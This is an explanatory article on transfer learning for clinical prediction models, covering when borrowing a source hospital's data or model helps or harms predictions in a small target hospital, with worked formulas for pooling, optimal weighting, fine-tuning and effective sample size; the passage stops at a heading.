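# When transfer learning helps a prediction model in a new population, and when it does harm

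## What is transfer to a new population, and when is it negative?

Transfer learning is the use of data from one population, or of a model built on those data, to make predictions in another. In medicine, the typical case is a small hospital that wants to predict which of its patients are likely to die but has few deaths on record, so it borrows a model from a large hospital that has recorded thousands. The large hospital's patients are the source population, called the development population in clinical papers such as *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The small hospital's patients are the target population. Borrowing from the source often gives the small hospital better predictions than it could get from its own records alone. Negative transfer occurs when borrowing makes the predictions worse, as it sometimes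 does.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning*, had little local data for predicting suicide attempts at individual hospitals in Connecticut. The 27 hospitals had 636,758 patients in total, but the median hospital had only 65 attempts in the follow-up year, and one had 12. At two hospitals with fewer than 20 attempts each in the test period, a model fitted to local records did no better than guessing. Such hospitals have good reason to use data from other hospitals, but not every hospital is a suitable source, because their patients differ. The rate of attempts ranged from 0.07% to 1.07%, and the share of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, ranged from 14% to 48%.

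### Discrimination and calibration

A risk model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

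*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical heart-attack model whose predicted risks are all 20 times too low. The error doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUROC, but a patient whose true risk is 40% is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. Milder versions occur in real data. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a neural network for intensive care from a Boston hospital that was retrained on data from Amsterdam, from Bern and from many US hospitals. The retrained models ranked patients by risk of death very well, with AUROCs of 0.955 or more, but their predicted risks were far too close together. The paper advises against using these risks as probabilities until each site has corrected them.

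### What the small hospital can do with the model

Direct transfer, which means using the large hospital's model unchanged, takes the least effort. It requires local outcome data only to check whether the model works.

Recalibration changes a little. A logistic regression model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results, and this sum, the linear predictor (LP), gives the patient's risk on the log-odds scale. The small hospital keeps the sum and fits

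log-odds of the new risk = a + b × LP

to its own patients. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, describe two versions. Intercept recalibration holds b at 1 and estimates only a, which moves everybody's risk up or down together. Logistic recalibration estimates b as well, which stretches or squeezes the spread of risks. Since the predictors keep their relative weights, neither version changes who ranks above whom (so long as b is positive), and the AUROC stays where it was. That is often enough. Elayan and colleagues cite APACHE III-j, a model from US intensive-care units that overestimated deaths among Japanese patients more than twofold until researchers recalibrated it on Japanese data.

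Recalibrating a model by estimating even two numbers takes more data than many hospitals have. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a Tennessee hospital network that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Under published sample-size guidelines, one of its two small hospitals needed 16,461 records to recalibrate but had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 but had 905.

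Fine-tuning goes further: the hospital starts from the source model's parameters and continues training on local patients, so every weight can change. Pooling trains one model on both hospitals' records, and the larger hospital tends to dominate. When Brown and colleagues pooled records across the Tennessee network to recalibrate its model, the main site supplied 88% to 97% of them, and the result was almost the same as using the main site's records alone.

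Finally, the hospital can reject the existing model and train a local-only one. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* advises against doing so too early, because updating an existing model generally means estimating fewer parameters than building a new one. The advice is sound as a default, but it assumes that the existing model contains information that is useful for predicting outcomes in the hospital's patients.

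### A definition of negative transfer

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) write in *Overcoming Negative Transfer* that, as far as they know, the study of negative transfer in machine learning began in 2005 with *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, by Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues. Rosenstein and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. They had 3,966 examples from 21 people, some from a military exercise and some from a university setting. For each target person, they gave the algorithm between 2 and 32 of that person's own examples, with or without another person's records. The extra records helped when the two people were similar and hurt when they were too different. Both effects shrank as the number of the target person's own examples grew.

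Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied the formal definition, which they then tried out on image recognition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data. Let R be the target risk, meaning the expected error of the finished model on people from the target population. Transfer is negative when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

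where ∅ stands for no source data. The right-hand side is the error of the local-only model.

It matters that the same A appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the small hospital fine-tunes the large hospital's neural network and finds that a logistic regression fitted to local records predicts better. The source data may have done harm, or a neural network may have been the wrong model for so few patients, whatever its starting weights. To find out which, the hospital has to train the same network on its local records alone.

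Wang and colleagues considered and rejected two other baselines. The first is the best model that any algorithm could produce from the target data. Nobody can compute it, and an algorithm that ignored the source completely would count as a case of negative transfer whenever it performed worse than that model. The second is the best result achievable without the source, which is compared with the best achievable with it. Transfer could never be negative by this definition, because one available algorithm is to discard the source data. The same objection applies to a measure that Zhang and colleagues repeat in their survey, which takes the smallest difference in error over all learning algorithms and counts transfer as negative if it is above zero. Discarding the source gives a difference of exactly zero, so the smallest difference can never be above zero.

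The definition isolates the effect of the source data. A hospital choosing which model to install should also consider the best local model of any type, because the choice of algorithm matters to patients only through the predictions it produces.

Wang and colleagues define the negative transfer gap as the error with the source minus the error without it, so a positive gap means harm. Transfer gain reverses the subtraction. It is the error of the local-only model minus the error of the model that used the source, so a gain below zero means negative transfer. For the AUROC, where higher is better, the gain is the AUROC with the source minus the AUROC without it.

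Chance in training can also distort the baseline. Pardo and colleagues trained a local-only network on the Bern data four times from different random starting points. Three runs reached an AUROC of about 0.97 for predicting mortality, and one reached 0.71. The network pretrained on Boston data and fine-tuned on Bern data scored 0.986. A researcher who had run only the local version that scored 0.71 would have reported a gain of nearly 0.28 from transfer, whereas the gain over the other three runs was about 0.02.

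### Three comparisons that studies mix

Papers on transfer compare direct transfer with a local-only model, an adapted model (recalibrated, fine-tuned or pooled) with a local-only model, or an adapted model with direct transfer. These comparisons are easy to confuse. Pardo and colleagues made all three comparisons on the same patients, and their mortality results for Amsterdam show how much the results can differ.

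| Comparison | AUROC | Difference | Can it show negative transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer against local-only | 0.489 against 0.963 | −0.474 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned against local-only | 0.974 against 0.963 | +0.011 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned against direct transfer | 0.974 against 0.489 | +0.485 | No |

These figures are optimistic for all the models that learned from local data, because they come from the last 48 hours of each stay, when death is easiest to predict. The comparison between rows is still useful. Unchanged, the Boston model ranked Amsterdam patients no better than chance. When training on Amsterdam data started from the Boston model, the result was slightly better than the local model. So it makes little sense to call a pair of hospitals a case of negative transfer without saying how the target hospital used the source. The improvement of 0.485 over the unchanged Boston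 model overstates the benefit of transfer, because the fine-tuned model scored only 0.011 higher than the local one.

A fine-tuned model can improve on direct transfer and still do worse than a model trained only on local data. For discharge within 48 hours, the unchanged Boston model scored 0.552 on the US multi-hospital data, the fine-tuned model 0.698, and the local-only model 0.716. The loss from transfer may be tiny, since it shrank to 0.005 when Pardo and colleagues accounted for the many overlapping time windows that each patient contributes. They claim no advantage for either approach.

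Adapting a borrowed model can make it worse, and this can be mistaken for negative transfer. In a simulation on US intensive-care records, Brown and colleagues recalibrated a main site's model for smaller sites and measured how far each version was from perfect calibration. At one small site in the South, the distance was 0.20 with a correction estimated from the main site's data and 0.77 with one estimated from local data. The local correction worked better at the other five small sites in the South and Northeast. The bad result is a reason not to recalibrate on too few patients, but it is not negative transfer, because both versions rest on the main site's model and neither was compared with a model built from local data alone.

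A model can lose accuracy in a new population even when transfer is positive. In *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built a model for heart-failure patients in England and applied it to patients at a Boston hospital. Its C-index, a measure related to the AUROC for outcomes that unfold over time, was 0.845 in England and 0.802 in Boston after fine-tuning. Despite this drop, the transfer was positive because the fine-tuned model beat both the unchanged English model and a model trained from scratch on the Boston patients. Conversely, Pardo and colleagues write that their unchanged mortality model "transferred well" to Bern, where it scored 0.868, but the transfer was negative because models trained only on local data typically scored about 0.97.

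### How two populations can differ

Two populations may differ in the distribution of the predictors X, in the risk of the outcome Y at given values of X, or in both.

Covariate shift is a difference in the distribution of X alone. Clinical writers usually call it a shift in case-mix. A specialist heart centre sees more high-risk patients than a general practitioner, but one may hope that two patients with the same risk factors face the same risk in either place (van Amsterdam, 2024, *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*). For this to hold in the data, the records have to contain enough of the risk factors. Swaminathan and colleagues mention CHARGE-AF, a model for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) that researchers developed in community cohorts. It underestimated risk among an academic hospital's stroke patients, whose underlying risk was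 higher than the model's predictors could account for.

Conditional shift is a difference between populations in the risk of Y at the same values of X. It can arise from how X is recorded, without any difference in biology. Research studies of prostate cancer record family history by protocol, even a harmless tumour in an elderly second-degree relative. Ordinary clinics tend to record it only when it is remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. Swaminathan and colleagues explain that a "yes" in the clinic's records therefore goes with a higher risk than a "yes" in the study's. A model that learned how much weight to give family history from one set of records will be wrong in the other.

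Prevalence, the share of people who have the outcome, can change for either reason. It can also change by itself, when diseased people look the same in both places, and healthy people do too, but the proportions differ. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University. If an image feature were four times as common in malignant masses as in benign ones at both sites, then by Bayes' rule a mass with that feature would have a 77% chance of being malignant at Duke and 59% at Emory. A change in prevalence alone is a mild form of conditional shift because it moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, which intercept recalibration can correct.

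Causal diagrams help to show which kind of shift to expect. They have a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. A mechanism is the process by which a variable's direct causes produce it, written as the distribution of that variable given those causes. Age and cholesterol help to cause later heart attacks, so forecasting a heart attack from them is causal prediction, and the mechanism is the risk of Y given X. Chest pain is an effect of a heart attack already under way, so diagnosing the attack from the pain is anticausal prediction, and the mechanism is the distribution of X given Y. The hospital is another point, with an arrow to whatever it changes. An arrow to age and cholesterol in the forecasting case means covariate shift, and an arrow to the heart attack in the diagnostic case means a change in prevalence. In either case, an arrow to the effect instead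 of the cause means that the mechanism differs between hospitals. Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, and the strength of that association can vary with the number of smokers. The arrows are assumptions and may be wrong. *Causality matters in medical imaging* recommends the diagrams mainly because they let other researchers see and dispute those assumptions, but acknowledges that working out the assumptions is the hard part.

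## How can data from another population make predictions worse?

A small hospital's estimates are noisy because they rest on few patients. Adding records from another hospital reduces the noise, but if the two populations differ, it also pulls the estimates towards values that are wrong for the small hospital. Transfer is negative when this pull reduces accuracy more than the lower noise improves it. For a single average, a short formula can be used to work out whether the added records help or harm, and much of what happens in larger models is a variation on it.

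### Pooling two hospitals to estimate one average

Suppose the small hospital wants to estimate its patients' average length of stay. It has n records, and the large hospital has N. The two hospitals' true averages differ by d, and within each hospital, stays vary around the average with variance s². The error of an estimate is its expected squared distance from the small hospital's true average. This error equals the estimate's variance plus the square of its bias. The variance measures how much the estimate would change from one sample of patients to the next. The bias is how far the estimate's average over many samples would be from the true average.

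The local-only estimate has no bias and a variance of s²/n. Pooling all the records cuts the variance to s²/(n + N). But a share N/(n + N) of those records comes from a population whose average is off by d, so the pooled estimate has a bias of dN/(n + N). Its error is

s²/(n + N) + d²N²/(n + N)²

which is smaller than s²/n exactly when

d² < s²(1/n + 1/N)

Suppose the large hospital has 5,000 records, and let s² be 1, so that d is in standard deviations of the outcome. If the outcome is death and about 10% of patients die, the standard deviation is 0.3, so a d of 0.1 is a difference of three percentage points. With 50 local records, the local-only error is 0.020. Pooling halves it to about 0.010 if d is 0.1, but nearly doubles it to 0.039 if d is 0.2. The two approaches have equal error when d is 0.14.

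If the small hospital has 500 records instead of 50 and d stays at 0.1, the local-only error falls to 0.002, while pooling gives about 0.008. Pooling now quadruples the error, whereas with 50 records it halved it. Whether a population is a good source therefore depends on how much data the target already has.

Collecting more source records doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse. As N grows, the pooled error approaches d², so pooling with a very large source helps only if d² is below s²/n. With 50 local records and a d of 0.2, adding 25 source records lowers the error from 0.020 to 0.018, adding 50 leaves it at 0.020, and adding 5,000 raises it to 0.039.

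Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, found the same pattern in regression with many predictors. They fitted one set of coefficients to both populations, with a separate scaling factor for each. One simulation had 100 predictors, 300 target records and a noise variance of 0.25. By their formula, which the simulation matched, source records always help if the squared distance between the two populations' true coefficients is below 0.125 and always do harm if it is above 0.375. Between those limits, they help up to a certain number and do harm beyond it. The lower limit is the local-only model's expected error from estimating its coefficients, just as s²/n is for a single average.

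Pooling can also do harm when d is zero, if the source records are much noisier than the local ones. The source's noise variance has to be more than 2 + N/n times the local one, which is three times if the hospitals are the same size, but 102 times if the source has 5,000 records and the target 50. The risk therefore hardly matters for the usual large source, and giving noisy records less weight removes it. Silvestrin, van Zanten and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning Across Datasets with Different Input Dimensions*, studied linear regression in which both populations have the same coefficients but the source lacks some of the predictors. They found that suitably weighted pooling is unbiased and does no worse than the target data alone. However, they assume that the missing predictors vary independently of the recorded ones, so that leaving them out only adds noise. If the source hospital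 never recorded smoking and its smokers tend to be older, the coefficient for age absorbs part of the effect of smoking, and the source estimates are biased.

### The best weight on the source

Pooling gives every record the same weight. A hospital can instead combine the two averages, with weight w on the source and 1 − w on its own. The error is then

(1 − w)² s²/n + w²(s²/N + d²)

and it is lowest when

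w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + s²/N + d²)

Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derive this result and show that the error at the best weight is the local-only error, s²/n, times 1 − w. Since w is always above zero, this error is always below s²/n. A hospital that knew d could therefore always reduce its error by using the source, though a large d would make the weight, and so the reduction, small.

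| Local records | d | Local-only error | Pooled error | Best weight on the source | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.66 | 0.0068 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0394 | 0.33 | 0.0134 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0084 | 0.16 | 0.0017 |

Pooling gives the source data a weight of 0.99 with 50 local records and 0.91 with 500, both far too high for these values of d.

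Chen and colleagues calculate that, even at the best weight, a source of any size is worth at most s²/d² extra local records. When d is 0.1, that limit is 100 records, which would triple the data of a hospital with 50 records but add only a fifth to the data of a hospital with 500.

### The harm comes from having to guess d

In practice the hospital doesn't know d. Its only evidence is the gap between the two sample averages, which has variance s²(1/n + 1/N). This is larger than s²/n, the variance of the local average. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that estimating the bias of the source is at least as hard as estimating the quantity the hospital originally wanted.

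Pooling stops reducing error once d reaches one standard error of its own estimate, and a difference that small is hard to detect. With 50 local records and a d of 0.2, pooling nearly doubles the error, but a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. A hospital that pooled whenever the test found no difference would therefore usually pool in this case.

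Chen and colleagues simulated this rule and several others, using 100 local records and 1,000 source records. Among the rules that used the data to decide how far to trust the source, testing first had the highest peak error, though its error also fell fastest once the difference was large. Plugging the estimated gap into the formula for the best weight gave the lowest peak error. No rule beat the local average at every value of d, and none could have, because Charles Stein proved in 1956 that, for a single average of normally distributed data, no estimator does at least as well as the sample average everywhere and better somewhere.

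Oberst and colleagues studied how to combine a small randomised trial with a large observational study, but the same statistics apply here. In one of their simulations, both datasets had 1,000 records and unit variance, so the pooling formula gives a break-even difference of 0.045. Of the rules they compared, the one that kept beating local data alone for longest did so up to a difference of about 0.06. It also plugs the estimated difference into the formula for the best weight. For all but one of the rules, the harm peaked at differences between 0.10 and 0.15, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. At larger differences, most rules stop using the source, and their error returns to the local-only level. For a single average, choosing the weight from the data therefore limits the loss from negative transfer but doesn't prevent it, whereas the loss from pooling keeps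 growing with the difference.

### A guarantee for models with five or more coefficients

Prediction models have many coefficients, and this changes what is possible. Chen and colleagues, working on a problem at Google, wanted to make predictions for a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers with help from a larger panel of volunteers. They fitted a linear regression to each dataset and averaged the coefficients, with a weight on the source of

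w = (p s²/n) / (p s²/n + p s²/N + D)

Here p is the number of coefficients, each s² is the noise variance estimated from the dataset whose size appears beneath it, and D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions for members of the small sample. This is the best weight for a single average, with estimates in place of the true values.

They proved that, with normally distributed errors, the combination has a lower expected squared error than least squares on the small sample alone, whatever the true difference between the populations. The result requires a model with at least five coefficients and at least ten error degrees of freedom (the number of local records minus the number of coefficients), so a hospital fitting five coefficients would need only 15 local records.

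More coefficients make the source's estimated weight more reliable. With one coefficient, chance can easily hide a harmful difference, and the source then gets far too much weight. With five or more, D adds up differences in several directions, and chance is unlikely to hide all of them at once. The reduction in variance then outweighs the harm from small errors in the weight.

Stein's work also implies that shrinking three or more estimates towards any fixed point can lower their total expected squared error. The hospital could have obtained a similar gain by shrinking its own coefficients towards zero. So when the source is badly wrong, the small remaining gain is not evidence that the source data are useful. Plain least squares is a weak baseline, and a fair test of transfer would also allow the local-only model some shrinkage.

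In *Divide-and-shrink*, Wang and Lin (2026) extend the guarantee to many other kinds of estimate and to sources that share only summary statistics. They call a method safe if using the source never raises the expected squared error above that of the target-only estimate, and they show that testing first and then pooling is not safe. Their method gains most when the populations are similar or when the true values are near zero. The gain near zero again reflects shrinkage, since the method pulls estimates towards zero.

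The size of the gain varies widely between methods. Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 local records, 10,000 source records and ten coefficients. When the populations did not differ, the error of local least squares was 3.18 times that of the best possible weighting. The combination with the proven guarantee reduced this ratio to 2.43. Another version penalised differences between the two sets of coefficients and chose the penalty with a standard model-selection criterion. Its ratio was 1.15, and with five or more coefficients it had lower error than local least squares at every level of bias they tried, but their theorem does not cover it. Pooling had a ratio of 1.01, but its error grew without limit as the populations became more different.

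The theorem concerns average error over patients whose predictors resemble those in the local sample, so some patients may get worse predictions while the average improves. Oberst and colleagues also note that shrinkage gives no guarantee for any single coefficient. The theorem is also limited to squared error in linear regression. Most clinical models predict whether something happens, and a hospital judges them by discrimination and calibration, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also doesn't protect a hospital that simply pools its records with someone else's, because the proof depends on choosing the weight from the data.

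The restriction to similar cases matters in real data. In *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*, Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021) predicted electricity demand in one US zone using 92 days of its own data, from October to December 2004, and a full year of data from another zone. Their model had six coefficients, so it met the theorem's size requirements. Yet both methods they took from Chen and colleagues, the weighted average and the penalised version, predicted demand in 2005 less accurately than the local-only model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the test covered all of 2005 and the theorem would cover only days like those in the autumn sample. A hospital that builds a model on winter admissions and uses it all year faces much the same problem.

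### Fine-tuning keeps the source where local data are weakest

Obst and colleagues were mainly interested in fine-tuning. They applied it to a linear model, using gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly moves the coefficients a small step in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. They proved that the result is always a mixture of the source coefficients and the local-only ones, and that the proportions differ from one direction to another. A direction is a combination of predictors. After k steps, the weight on the source in a given direction is

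(1 − step size × eigenvalue)^k

The eigenvalue measures how much information the local records contain about that direction. It is the sum of all local patients' squared values along it.

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients and the predictors are unrelated to one another. Age, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, has an eigenvalue of about 500. A rare condition that ten patients have, coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, has an eigenvalue of about 10. With a step size of 0.001, the source's weight after ten steps is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001, for age and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, for the rare condition. The fine-tuned model's estimate for age then comes almost entirely from local patients, but its estimate for the rare condition still comes mostly from the source. Even after 100 steps, the source's weight for the condition is 0.37.

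This is a sensible way to combine the two, because the source supplies information that the local data lack. However, the weight depends only on the step size, the eigenvalue and the number of steps, not on whether the source is accurate about the rare condition. If the condition is more dangerous at the small hospital than in the source population, the fine-tuned model underestimates its risk, and there are too few local patients to correct the error quickly.

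Other ways of fine-tuning behave similarly. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, fit the target data with a penalty for moving away from the source coefficients. With a penalty of strength λ, the source gets a weight of λ/(λ + eigenvalue), which is again largest where local information is scarcest. A hospital can also copy some of the source model's weights and never update them. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021), a theoretical study of classification, finds that this is useful only when target data are scarce, and that it does harm when the similarity between the two tasks falls below a critical level.

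### One patient can gain while another loses

Because the source's weight varies by direction, so does the effect of transfer. Obst and colleagues work out the transfer gain, in expected squared error, for each patient separately. If x is the list of the patient's predictor values, the gain is xᵀHx, where the matrix H is the same for all patients. An expression of this form can be positive for some values of x and negative for others. For a patient who differs from the average by one unit in a single direction, and if the source's predictors are unrelated to one another too, it reduces to

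gain = (s²/e)[1 − (1 − w)²] − w² s²/E − w² g²

where w is the weight on the source, e and E are the eigenvalues in the target and the source, and g is the true difference between the two populations' coefficients. The first term is the local noise that fine-tuning removes. The other two are the noise and the squared bias that it brings in from the source.

Suppose that the hospital with 500 patients has ten with rare condition A and ten with rare condition B, that no patient has both, and that the source has 100 patients with each condition. With s² at 1 and ten steps of fine-tuning as before, transfer lowers the error for each group by 0.099 by removing noise from the local estimates, and raises it by 0.008 by adding the source's own noise. If the coefficient for condition A is the same in both hospitals, the error for its patients falls by 0.091. If the coefficients for condition B differ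 by 0.4, bias adds 0.131, and the error for its patients rises by 0.040. The average error over both groups still falls, so a hospital that checked only its overall error would conclude that transfer had worked, even though the local model would have been better for patients with condition B.

Obst and colleagues found a similar split in a simulation with a single predictor and a curved relationship to the outcome. The 60 target observations had predictor values between −3 and 1, and the 600 source observations had values between 0 and 3. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model was clearly worse than the local one between −2 and −1, where there were no source data. After 405 steps, the number chosen by the study's tuning rule, transfer helped almost everywhere. But training for longer is not always better, because the source's weight keeps shrinking until the fine-tuned model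 is the same as the local one and the gain is zero. The gain depends on true coefficients that nobody knows, so Obst and colleagues also built a hypothesis test for whether it is positive or negative.

### When the model has more weights than the data can determine

So far, using the source has meant accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, which is also how *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, describes transfer learning. The trade can reverse when predictors outnumber records. Many sets of coefficients then fit the local data perfectly, and a common method is to choose the set with the smallest values overall, which amounts to guessing zero wherever the data provide no information. That guess is itself biased. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) finds that using a source in this situation always adds variance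 and helps only if it reduces the bias by more. With uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, transfer makes predictions worse once the difference between the two populations' coefficients is at least as large as the target's coefficients themselves, because zero is then a better guess than the source's coefficients.

Neural networks usually have more weights than records too, and a network trained from scratch starts with weights close to zero. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, proved that a well-trained source network can do harm in this setting. They studied small two-layer networks of the kind used for images. One part of each input carried a signal about the correct label, and the other part was only noise. The source and target tasks shared some of the signal, and the rest was specific to each task. They trained a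 network on the source task, copied a share of its filters (the sets of weights that detect patterns) into a new network, gave the remaining filters small random values and trained the whole new network on the target task. They compared it with the same network started from random values only.

Copying helped when the shared signal was strong, and it helped more when there was more source data or the data was cleaner. When the shared signal was weak, a good source model could make the target model worse. Training on the source gives the copied filters large weights. These filters pick up little of the target's signal because they mostly respond to features that matter only in the source. But their large weights magnify noise, and the target network then fits the noise in its few training examples. This harm comes from added variance, whereas the harm in the pooled average came from bias.

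The proof gives a condition under which transfer is certain to be negative. Let r be the share of filters copied, multiplied by the ratio of source to target records and by the ratio of target to source noise variance. The condition is that r is large enough and the target's whole signal is at least r times as strong as the shared part, with strength measured as squared length. If half the filters are copied, the source has ten times as many records and the noise is equal, r is 5, so the condition requires the shared part to make up at most a fifth of the signal's strength. The proof gives no minimum value for r, so the condition can't serve as a practical cutoff.

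In a simulation with 1,000 source and 100 target examples, Yuan and colleagues varied the shared signal while holding the target's total signal constant, so that the task was equally hard without transfer. When the shared signal was zero, accuracy was lower with transfer than without it. Transfer improved accuracy in all their experiments with real photographs, which used much deeper networks. In one, a network sorting images into 20 categories scored 68% when trained from scratch, 71% with weights from a model trained on 40 other categories, and 80% with weights from a model trained on 80. The evidence of harm therefore comes only from the proof and the simulation, both for two-layer networks. Everyday photographs probably share too much visual structure for transfer to do harm.

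## How much is a source record worth in the target population?

For a single average, a source of any size is worth at most s²/d² extra local records. The effective sample size of a set of source records is the number of target records that would improve the model by the same amount. If 10,000 records from a large hospital help a small hospital as much as 100 more of its own would, their effective sample size is 100. Theorists have worked out effective sample sizes for classification, where a model predicts whether each patient will have the outcome.

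The results concern excess error, the share of patients a classifier misclassifies minus the share the best possible classifier would. Even the best classifier makes mistakes, because outcomes depend partly on chance. If it misclassifies 12% of patients and the hospital's model misclassifies 15%, the excess error is three percentage points. A minimax rate describes how fast excess error falls as records accumulate, for the best possible learning method in the worst case the assumptions allow. With n records, the rate is 1/n in the easiest problems, so ten times as many records cut excess error to a tenth. In the noisiest problems the rate is 1/√n, so the same increase cuts it only to about a third.

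### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied populations that share the same best classifier, although their patients differ and their risks may differ too. They describe how well one population serves as a source for another with a transfer exponent, r. It is the smallest number for which every classifier under consideration satisfies

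target excess error ≤ C × (source excess error)^(1/r)

where C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and a classifier is within one percentage point of the best in the source. In the target, it is then also within one point of the best if r is 1, but it may be up to 10 points worse than the best if r is 2, and up to 32 points worse if r is 4.

This inequality gives the effective sample size. In an easy problem, n source records reduce the source excess error to about 1/n. The target excess error is then at most about 1/n^(1/r), the same as with n^(1/r) target records. The same equivalence holds in noisier problems, and no method can do better in the worst case. So, up to constants, 10,000 source records count as 10,000 target records if r is 1, as 100 if r is 2, and as 10 if r is 4.

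The exponent r is large when the source has few patients near the decision boundary. Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood marker, scaled to run from −1 to 1, is above 0, and the model has to learn this cut-off. The target hospital has equal numbers of patients at every value. At the source hospital, the number of patients at each value is proportional to its distance from the cut-off. A model that puts the cut-off at 0.1 misclassifies 5% of target patients but only 0.5% of source patients. At 0.01, the figures are 0.5% and 0.005%. Cutting the target error tenfold therefore means cutting the source error a hundredfold, so r is 2. The patients closest to the cut-off determine how precisely the model can place it. The closest of 10,000 source patients would typically be about 0.01 away, as would the closest of 100 target patients.

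If the two hospitals swap roles, r becomes ½, and 100 source records are worth about 10,000 of the target's own. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. A hospital with many borderline patients is therefore a good source for one that sees mostly clear-cut cases, but the reverse is not true. Many common measures of the difference between two populations don't show this asymmetry, because they give the same value in both directions. They can also make a source look less useful than it is. If the marker runs from 0 to 2 at the source and from 0 to 1 at the target, with a cut-off of 0.5 at both, r is 1. The only drawback is that half of the source patients lie outside the target's range and don't help find the cut-off. Yet two standard measures put the difference at 0.25, and under error bounds built on them, the excess error may never fall below 25 percentage points.

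The source's effective sample size adds to the number of target records, and the sum is at most twice the larger of the two. Since rates ignore constant factors, a hospital could attain the best possible rate by discarding the less informative dataset. The hospital may not know which dataset that is, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that attains the rate without knowing this, up to a logarithmic factor. The method picks the classifier with the lowest error on the source records from those whose error on the target records is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest.

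Shabanzadeh and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, the error of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) falls at a strictly faster rate with the source and target datasets together than with either alone. They also show that the target hospital can achieve the best rate with just the fitted source model, without the source records.

### Risks that differ in strength

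Two hospitals can have a similar mix of patients but different risks. In *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, Cai and Wei (2019) analysed the case in which the two risks always fall on the same side of 50%, so the best classifier is the same for both. Their relative signal exponent, g, compares how far the two risks are from 50%. The source risk's distance must be at least a constant times the target risk's distance raised to the power g.

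If g is 2 and the constant is 1, a patient with a 90% risk in the target has a risk of at least 66% in the source, and a patient with a 60% risk in the target may have a risk of only 51% in the source. An outcome at 51% risk is nearly a coin toss, so source records carry little information about borderline patients. The effective sample size of n source records is

n^((2b + k)/(2gb + k))

where k is the number of predictors and b describes how smoothly the target risk changes from one patient to a similar one. With two predictors, b at 1 and g at 2, the power is 4/6, and 10,000 source records count as about 464 target records. If g is 1, they count in full. If g is below 1, a source record is worth more than a target record, because the source's outcomes are more clear-cut.

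### The floor when the best classifiers differ

The formula n^(1/r) doesn't help when the two populations have different best classifiers, because r is then infinite. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that source records alone can then leave an excess error that only target records can remove. Suppose the source's best classifier misclassifies four percentage points more target patients than the target's own best classifier does. A hospital that learned the source's best classifier perfectly would still have an excess error of four points in the target population.

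Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, express the limit as an effective sample size. In their model, the source's decision boundary is rotated away from the target's by an amount they call the tilt. They also measure how strongly the source's outcomes follow the target's boundary. With m source records, the effective sample size is, up to constants,

strength² / (1/m + tilt²)

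If the strength is 1 and the tilt is 0.1, 100 source records count as 50 target records, 10,000 count as 99, and no number counts as more than 100. This limit is strength²/tilt², which has the same form as the limit for a single average. There is a limit because several target boundaries are compatible with the same source population, and we cannot tell from source records which one is right.

Adding source populations may lower the error floor when adding records from the same populations would not. *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model* (2026) gives an error bound that is flat at first as source data grow, then falls steadily, then reaches a second plateau. This second plateau, where more records per population make no difference, is lower when there are more source populations.

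### A simple difference can be learned

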